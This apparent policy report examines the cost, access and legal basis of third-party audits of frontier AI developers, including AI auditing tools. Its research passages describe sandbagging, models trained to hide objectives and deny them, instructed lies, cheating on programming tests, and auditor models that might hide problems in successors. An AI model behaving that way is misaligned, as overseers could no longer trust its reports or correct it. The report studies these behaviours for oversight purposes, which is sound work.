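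The limits on questions and dates did more harm. Under those limits, even a hundred experts with a year to work could not have told the public whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, so the investigation falls short of a third-party audit.

OpenAI also controlled how complete the evidence was. On August 3 the team proposed collecting a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with what it had already provided because collecting the rest would take too long. Less than two weeks later, after the random check had shown how much was missing, OpenAI supplied most of what the team wanted.

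### Does an audit team need a counterpart for every developer role?

Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are no use without it. The OpenAI investigation is close to a literal test of that claim, because the team received the agents' message board as about 1.2 million raw entries.

Chiodo is right about the first visit. The full set of entries arrived late on the final day, and the team could not draw confident conclusions from it. The researchers also did not know how OpenAI had selected the transcripts, and an auditor has to ask a person that kind of question.

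But the rest of the case is evidence against his view. By the end of that first visit, the team had spoken to about eight of the nine OpenAI researchers it interviewed in all, and it still had a poor understanding of the incident. The breakthrough came in mid-August, when more than a thousand further transcripts let the team trace who had written each message and who had acted on it. Talking to OpenAI's staff helped the team get the right documents and interpret them, but could not have replaced the documents, because the staff were still working out what had happened themselves.

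AI companies can also set conditions on auditors' access to their employees. Mother Jones reports that Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months in the company's next round of assessments, but OpenAI will choose which employees the auditors can speak to.

Chiodo also sees a danger in long stays, because auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks make friends there and then find it hard to criticize. Six days is probably too short for that, but METR's concern for its working relationships suggests that auditors can feel a similar pressure without a long stay.

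He also argues that an audit team needs expertise that matches the development team's role for role, and that nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart on the audit team. The OpenAI investigation doesn't test this claim, although it appears to fit. Three AI safety researchers studied the agents' behavior and reasoning, but OpenAI had excluded training, security and safeguards, so we can't tell whether the three could have handled those subjects.

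METR's 2025 review is better evidence, and it suggests the rule is too strict for a narrow audit. METR could usefully criticize one set of experiments without having a specialist for every job at OpenAI. The rule makes more sense for auditing a whole company, because a team without a security engineer, for example, might have to accept the developer's word that its systems are secure.

An audit team can mirror every role at the developer without matching its headcount, because one auditor can cover a role that hundreds of employees share. The hypothetical audit in the first section includes enough expert hours for 25 specialists to work two weeks each. Finding those specialists would probably be harder than paying them, since the people who know these jobs best are likely to work for the developers.

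## What level of assurance is being asked for, and its price

An audit needs more specialists the more certain people want to be of its conclusion. A few people can finish in a few weeks if they can take the developer's documents at face value, but several teams may have to work all year if the conclusion has to hold even when the developer is lying. Brundage and colleagues divide this range into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

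### The four levels

AAL-1 gives limited assurance about a single AI system. The auditor tests several versions of the system with roughly the access a customer would have, plus extra permissions such as switching off safety filters and reading the model's written reasoning. The auditor also reads a few internal documents and interviews key staff. This can uncover a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, such as writing working code for a cyberattack. Because the auditor mostly has to rely on what the company says, the review can't uncover a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. In some other fields, a review this light would not count as an audit.

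At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand. The developer provides gray-box access to its main systems, samples of its training logs, and records of how it divides its computing power. The auditor repeats some of the developer's own evaluations and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor can also use statistical patterns in the outputs to check whether the model under test is the one customers are using. Interviews across several departments help the auditor find out whether people follow the written policies.

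An AAL-2 audit should catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results. But the auditor assumes that the sampled parts are typical and that nobody is hiding anything, so a secret training run would probably go unnoticed.

AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. The auditors stay for years, have white-box access to every model, and may examine any system or decision. They follow big training runs and releases as they happen. They also account for the company's use of computing power, which should expose any large run it has not disclosed. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

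At AAL-4, auditors assume the company has plenty of money and is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams check the same claims and make unannounced inspections. They take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control, and think the United States and China might need audits like this to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety. A completely new way of cheating could still get past these audits.

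| Level | Typical length | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

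The last two dates depended on large investments starting soon. Early 2027 is only weeks away, and the limits OpenAI set on its investigators in August suggest that developers are not ready to let outsiders examine whatever they like.

That investigation also shows that real audits may not fit neatly into the levels. The team read internal transcripts that an AAL-1 auditor would rarely see. But it could not run the main model involved, and even an AAL-1 auditor can run the system under audit.

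Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that "leading" could, for example, mean any company that has produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

### How far to trust the prices

Brundage and colleagues call their estimates loose, with "very high uncertainty," and do not show a calculation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that test AI systems or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. This could bias the figures upward, since future auditors gain from high fees, or downward, since advocates of mandatory audits gain if audits look affordable.

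At $150 an hour, the AAL-1 price of $300,000 to $600,000 pays for 2,000 to 4,000 hours of work, with nothing left for computing. The invented audit in the first section, with 2,000 hours and 4,000 runs, cost $380,000, which is within that range. But 4,000 runs without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,300, and only if the runs are independent. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 for a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $796,000 in computing, more than the top AAL-1 price.

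The OpenAI investigation used $400,000 in credits and roughly $32,000 worth of on-site labor. The total of about $432,000 is in the middle of the AAL-1 range and doesn't include three weeks of writing. The investigation answered seven questions about one incident. An audit that also covered training, security and safeguards would presumably have cost much more.

The AAL-3 figure looks low too. If "several million" means $5 million, it would pay for about 17 full-time staff, again with nothing left for computing. They would have to keep up with every model, data center and important safety decision at a company with thousands of employees.

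Brundage and colleagues expect automation to bring costs down, and some early spending on tools will not need repeating. But they warn that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the consequences of a missed problem get worse, which could cancel out the savings.

### Why one audit turns into many

The prices depend on the audit's scope, which tends to grow. Suppose a developer has three models and offers each in four configurations, with different filters, tools and permissions, making 12 systems in all. Running the invented audit's $80,000 set of tests on each would cost $960,000. If the developer then adds a web browser that users can switch on or off in every configuration, there are 24 systems and the tests cost $1.92 million.

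An auditor who tests only a few of the 12 may be wrong to assume that the rest are similar, for two reasons that Brundage and colleagues give. A small change, such as relaxing a filter, can make the same model much easier to misuse. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it when another program splits the request into harmless-looking steps.

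The weakest point may lie outside the developer's products. If a developer protects its public service well but stores its weights carelessly, a thief can take the weights and run the model without any of the safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have had AI research stolen. To cover this risk, an auditor needs a security specialist and access to the computers that hold the weights, however well the model did in its tests.

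The findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company at the speed at which it changes:

- Management, safety culture and security change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough.
- Training runs, releases and serious incidents should each prompt a new review.
- Filters, tools and model behavior can change at any time, so software should monitor them continuously and raise an alert when something no longer matches what the auditor approved.

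They also want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. An auditor might approve a system in March on the assumption that a certain filter is active. If the developer loosens the filter in April, the approval lapses even though the model has not changed.

A few reviews a year can cost nearly as much as a permanent team. Four AAL-1 reviews would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, not far below the estimate for AAL-3. A permanent team might be better value, because it doesn't have to learn how the company works each time. The disadvantage, which Chiodo sees in long stays, is that auditors may become too friendly with the staff.

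### Compared with what developers earn and spend

These prices are very small for the largest developers. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI takes about 38 minutes to bring in $5 million, enough for a year of AAL-3 auditing, and less than five minutes to bring in the top price of an AAL-1 audit.

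For a smaller developer, spending is a better guide than revenue to whether it can pay for an audit, because investors fund most of what it spends. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, each in total over three years. A company just above both limits takes in about $17 million a year and spends about $333 million. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 6% of its annual revenue but only 0.3% of its annual spending.

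Large public companies already pay much more than this to have their accounts audited. Many of the biggest US companies pay over $10 million a year, and some pay several times that. Even at the highest AAL estimates, assurance would therefore add only modestly to the audit bill of a company like Google or Meta.

But the comparison also casts doubt on the estimates, because auditing an AI company's systems would probably not cost less than auditing its accounts. Financial auditors work with established standards and with records that companies keep partly for auditors. AI auditors have neither yet, and at the higher levels of assurance they also have to detect deliberate deception by experts.

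Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* also notes that AI auditors are mostly new and have much less reputation to lose than accounting firms. An accounting firm risks its reputation on every audit it signs, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud.

### What the states require

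Developers' ability to pay matters most where they are required to buy an audit. Illinois is still the only state that requires one. California and New York law have nothing comparable to Illinois's annual audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Breaking the Illinois law carries a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The maximum first penalty is about the price of one AAL-2 audit, so bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine to a large developer.

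According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience with the safety of frontier models, judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. A company that becomes a large developer under the act after January 1, 2028 has 90 days to hire an auditor.

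This is an audit of compliance, and the law does not refer to assurance levels. Much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks, but vaguer promises leave the auditor less to check. An auditor might be able to do most of the work by reading documents and interviewing staff, with little or no testing of models. Such an audit could cost less than $300,000, but it would reveal little about what the models can do.

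California has instead chosen to regulate auditors. Since January 2026, its main frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. A second law, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, requires a state agency to recognize qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations".

SB 813 requires the agency only to develop its application requirements and criteria by January 1, 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so the first certified auditors could appear later. News reports have made the deadline sound stricter; *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) says the state must certify auditors by that date. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

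SB 813 explicitly makes using one of these organizations voluntary. Some developers may still use one, because a court deciding whether an AI system caused harm can consider that the developer had an audit, although the audit does not settle the case. The agency must also accept audits done for similar rules elsewhere where possible, so a developer that has already paid for an Illinois audit might not need to pay for a second one to meet California's standard.

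Other states have gone less far. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 without an audit requirement. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes Connecticut's law as narrower, with rules on whistleblowers and on reporting risks inside the company. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors, which might lead to a bill in early 2027.

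Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses that Illinois, California and New York share most of their definitions and thresholds. Both descriptions are fair, but the similarity matters more for audit demand. If other states copy Illinois's audit requirement, it will mostly apply to the same few companies, and one audit might satisfy several states.

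### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed the most detailed federal audit system. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have required audits twice a year for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies the draft would have covered.

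In July they replaced the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which has two levels of auditing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every large developer would need an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to assess it continuously. The organization could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

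The continuous assessment would be much harder than the annual audit. The assessors would have to decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Nobody can measure the chance of such an event by running a model a few thousand times, so the assessors would have to rely heavily on judgment.

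This comes close to AAL-3 in duration and access. However, the bill has the developer hire and pay its assessor, whereas Brundage and colleagues say someone else must fund an AAL-3 audit. The penalties are also far higher than in Illinois, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that went without an assessor for a week could owe more than a year's assessment would likely cost.

The bill has been with House committees since July 23. In September, OpenAI said it supported parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed such a federal requirement.

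One dispute is whether states could still have their own audit rules. The July version would stop them from imposing new ones, and Trahan's summary says it is aimed at laws like the one in Illinois. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the revised text had not yet been released. It also reported that Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, was writing an auditing bill that would set a minimum standard for the states.

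Anthropic has drafted a bill and shown it to members of Congress. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the framework behind the bill, a company that trains very large models would have to comply if its yearly AI revenue topped $500 million or its AI research spending topped $1 billion a year, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft bill would also override some state rules on outside evaluation.

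Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a federal law in 2027, but they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, well short of two-thirds. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry down.

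### Voluntary commitments

Trump supports voluntary audits. On September 29 he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports.

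This was a change of direction for the administration. Eastland recalls in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". But the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they should apply.

The companies agreed to the first deadlines on December 3. They are to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for their technical safeguards by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline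 for finishing.

Four weeks is a very short time to choose an auditor and agree on what that auditor may see. The deadline also falls before the minimum standards are due, and a year before California has to publish its criteria for a qualified auditor. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract for a small review. But six signed contracts would give auditors the first indication of what developers are willing to accept.

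Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to use independent evaluators before the accord. Both have also moved toward having outsiders on site, Anthropic through Amodei's September proposal and OpenAI through a planned four-month stay by Apollo Research. Four months is long enough for an AAL-2 audit. But to find out whether staff follow the rules, an auditor needs to choose whom to interview, and OpenAI has kept that choice.

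The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a more detailed voluntary scheme from July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, but Meta refused to sign the code.

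The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. Because of this second exception, a shortage of auditors would reduce the number of audits even if every developer kept its commitments.

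| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Law; audits start in 2028 | Annual compliance audit |
| California SB 53 | In force | No audit |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Standards for auditors, but no duty to hire one |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No audit |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Annual audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers |
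| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | Periodic outside evaluation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor hired by December 31 |
| EU code | Voluntary | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |

### How many audits a year

Suppose each developer has one main audit a year and a smaller review after each major release, and that some jurisdictions refuse to accept audits done for others. The yearly demand is then:

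Audits per year = developers × (1 + release reviews per developer) × separate sets of audits

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of companies building frontier AI at roughly five. Six companies signed the accord, though one, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. A law that also covered less advanced developers, or more foreign ones, might apply to ten companies.

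The number of releases is harder to estimate because someone has to decide which ones are major. Anthropic released at least three new models in 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2), so three reviews a year is a reasonable middle assumption. Six reviews would also allow for serious incidents and large changes to existing systems.

Whether developers need separate sets of audits depends on politics. Only Illinois currently requires an audit, so one set is enough. If Europe and the United States each insisted on their own auditors, every developer would need two sets.

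The table below uses AAL-1 prices for the release reviews and $1 million for each AAL-2 audit. The low case includes only the main annual audit, at AAL-1. The staff estimates assume that labor is four-fifths of the price, as in the invented audit, and that experts cost $150 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Main annual audit | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-2 |
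| Release reviews per developer | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Separate sets of audits | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Audits per year | 5 | 24 | 140 |
| Total cost | $1.5–3 million | $11–17 million | $56–92 million |
| Full-time experts | 4–8 | 30–45 | 150–245 |

The low case is roughly what Illinois will require in 2028, if its auditors work at AAL-1. The middle case is close to what Brundage and colleagues recommend for the leading developers. For all six companies together, it would cost about as much as one very large company's financial audit.

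The difference between the middle and high cases comes mostly from additional release reviews and a second set of audits. Going from six developers to ten raises the number of audits by two-thirds, while going from three release reviews to six raises it by three-quarters, and adding a second set of audits doubles it. Governments could therefore avoid a lot of work by accepting one another's audits, as SB 813 encourages California to do. Some duplication would remain, because an Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with a law, while an evaluator under the EU code tests a particular model.

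If each of the accord's six signers took in a permanent team of AAL-3 auditors at $5 million a year, the total would be $30 million a year, and separate release reviews would be unnecessary. At the same prices and labor share, this would take about 80 full-time experts.

These totals are probably too low, since $1 million is the minimum estimate for AAL-2 and recent models cost more to test than those of January 2026. They also include only one auditor per set of audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If Purser is right, the same number of audits will need more experts each year.

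## Making audits cheaper with deeper access and AI auditors

If each audit needs more expert work every year, auditors will have to get more out of each hour and dollar. They could ask developers for deeper access, let AI systems do more of the work, or reuse test results that others have paid for. All three can save money, but they also make the auditor more dependent on others, usually the developer.

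### Why auditors want more than black-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testing a model only from the outside is inefficient. Nobody can try every possible input, so the tester has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model toward a harmful answer, instead of estimating this from many queries. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by first working them out on models with public weights.

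Deeper access also lets an auditor retrain the model. Developers train models to withhold dangerous knowledge, but retraining on a small number of new examples can undo this. This matters if someone could steal the weights or if customers can retrain the model.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. The auditor could compare the answers the model gives conservative and liberal users, but finding no difference in 500 pairs of questions is weak evidence about the next pair. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity reveals the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model probably can't tailor its answers that way, although the auditor's method may have missed the signal.

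They also want auditors to see the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. This would save expert time because finding the right settings for retraining a model can take weeks or months, and the developer has already done it.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and stress that it shows how the system actually behaves, works on any type of system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests of a public product also help independence, because anyone with an account can repeat them, while only people the developer admits can repeat a white-box test.

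*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out several reasons for developers to refuse deeper access. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design. An evaluator could misuse a version without safety measures, or carry know-how from one developer to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time and can delay a release. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

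Most of these problems have known remedies. The developer can run the auditor's analysis on its own servers so the weights never leave, or have the auditor work in a secure room on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, because rival companies regularly recruit them. Secrecy therefore seems a better argument for safeguards than for refusing access. But a developer with no legal duty to give access still has little reason to help outsiders find faults in its product.

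### How much access can replace other resources

Discussions of auditor access usually leave out how much testing the auditor can afford. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied both. They trained a probe, a small neural network that answers one audit question from whatever the auditor is allowed to see. They changed how much of the model's internal activity the probe received, how many queries it could learn from, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. They then looked for different combinations that gave equally good audits.

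A neural network processes its input in layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and deeper access meant seeing more of them, starting with the one nearest the output.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Queries | 4–100 per estimate | 1–1,400 per model | 100–3,000 per model |
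| Probe parameters | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |
| What helped most | More queries, larger probe | Deeper access | The hidden layer nearest the output |

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs can estimate it without deeper access.

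In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor might ask about a loan applicant whom the model rejects, and the developer secretly gives the model a similar applicant whom it accepts. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

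A probe given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the number behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carried traces of the applicant the developer had actually submitted. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

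The third task used language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some replies were lies the models had been instructed to tell. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

More data could partly replace access to hidden layers here. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, it was 0.98. Adding one layer therefore raised the score more than a 30-fold increase in data did. If the same were true of agent runs costing $26.54 each, access to that layer would save an auditor about $77,000, because 2,900 fewer runs would be needed.

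This could be useful in negotiations. A developer that refuses to open its model could offer a fairness auditor more free queries instead. For lie detection, it could reveal one layer and keep the rest secret. But how well extra data can replace deeper access depends on the model. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where extra transcripts did make up for the missing layers.

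The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one new kind, wrong answers that a model gave under pressure but not in neutral conditions. Extra transcripts usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, and extra access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to the original lies. Auditors can't know in advance how a frontier model might lie, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well a probe would work in an audit.

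The small classifiers had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters each. They show that some questions need internal access and others don't, but not how much access an auditor of a frontier system needs. The researchers also trained the probes on examples they had already labeled as honest or false, whereas an auditor may have no confirmed lies to train on. However, a better probe might achieve the same results with less access.

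"Compute" in this study also means the size of the probe, and even the largest probe would be very cheap to run. The finding that compute mattered little for lie detection is compatible with AISI's finding that agents need large token budgets to show what they can do.

### How an AI auditor works

AI systems can do much of the work in an audit. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that uses one AI model to test another. A person writes a few sentences describing a scenario, such as a hospital where an AI system reviews a difficult case. One file in the scenario shows that administrators will shut down any system that keeps recommending expensive treatments. Another contains a setting that turns off the monitoring.

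The auditor model writes the files, plays the administrator and invents the results when the target uses software. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, picks out key passages and scores the transcript on 36 scales, including one for deceiving the user. A person can then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores first.

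Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building an experiment from scratch, but recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes. Somebody still had to think of the experiment, and Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, though good at writing variations on existing ones.

The target may also notice that it is being tested, for instance from the auditor's wording. Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in ordinary chats. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor the instructions, software tools and code used in real deployments. The realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the target's rate of cheating did not change significantly. An outside auditor would often need to get this material from the developer, so cheaper testing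 can depend on deeper access.

According to *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, Petri also creates a new environment for each run by default, which makes repeated runs hard to compare. Auditor models have also had safety training, and *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors often refuse to play malicious users or fail to get harmful work out of the target, which makes the target look safer than it is.

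### How often AI auditors find planted flaws

Researchers can test an auditor by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test with four human teams. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

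In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same problem to an AI investigator. The investigator succeeded in only 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on an early theory. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Even that rate may be too favorable, because Anthropic had also used this problem to develop the agent. A second agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors, but only after a person had reviewed many suspicious transcripts.

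Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An investigator based on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts.

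These rates are generous because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten. But a single investigation is cheap. The investigator wrote about 25,000 tokens, which would cost $1 even at Fable 5.2's prices, not counting the text it read or the cost of running the target and the tools.

Repeating a cheap investigation doesn't help much if the auditor keeps looking in the wrong place. In one group of models biased against AI regulation, the basic investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. Tools that suggested what to look for raised this to between 8 and 15. On the models best at hiding their behavior, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

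White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools. On the easiest models they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the hardest they lowered it slightly. This is consistent with the study by Goyal and colleagues, because their probes answered one fixed question after seeing labeled examples, while the investigator had to work out what the question was. In one case, a white-box tool pointed to the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model was cheating on programming tests.

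AI auditors also seem to rely heavily on what a model writes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an auditing agent that looked for racial, gender and age bias in medical models. It found racial bias most often and age bias least. Without white-box tools, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. This is a bad sign for audits of newer models, which may hide such information, as Transluce found when models recognized who the user was.

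### False alarms cost more than tokens

AI auditors can also look for problems in existing transcripts. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a language model on records of safe and unsafe agent behavior. It caught 81.5% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones, using an average of 47,800 tokens per record. To use fewer tokens, a second version applied simple rules to decide when to call the language model. After tuning, it caught 72.8% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the safe ones, using 14,600 tokens per record.

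Suppose an audit produces 1,000 transcripts, ten of which contain serious misconduct. We assume that tokens cost $1 per million and that an expert paid $150 an hour needs ten minutes to check each flagged transcript.

| | Full AI reader | Cheaper tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts caught | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 117 | 58 |
| Token cost | $48 | $15 |
| Cost of checking the flags | About $3,100 | About $1,600 |

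Checking the flags costs far more than the tokens, so a lower false-alarm rate saves more money than a cheaper model. But lowering that rate can also reduce safety, since the cheaper version misses one more bad transcript. Without tuning, the cheaper version caught only 37.0% of the unsafe records and raised more false alarms than the full reader.

### When one developer supplies both auditor and target

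Suppose two AI auditors each miss 30% of problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 9%. If they have the same blind spots, together they still miss 30%, and the second auditor adds to the cost without finding any more problems.

Models from the same developer are more likely to share blind spots, because they often have similar training data and methods. If that training led the target to treat some kind of deception as normal, the auditor may also treat it as normal and fail to report it. In the worst case, an auditor could deliberately hide problems in its successor. Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and has published a system card (its report on a model's testing) that includes both an automated audit and a section called "Claude's review of this assessment".

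Direct evidence that AI judges favor their own developer's models is mixed. When Anthropic used five models as judges in its Petri tests, GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models as better behaved than the other judges did. *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that some older Claude models gave higher scores to transcripts labeled as Claude's. For two newer models, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But that test measured whether a label changed the score, and a judge that ignores labels can still share the target's blind spots.

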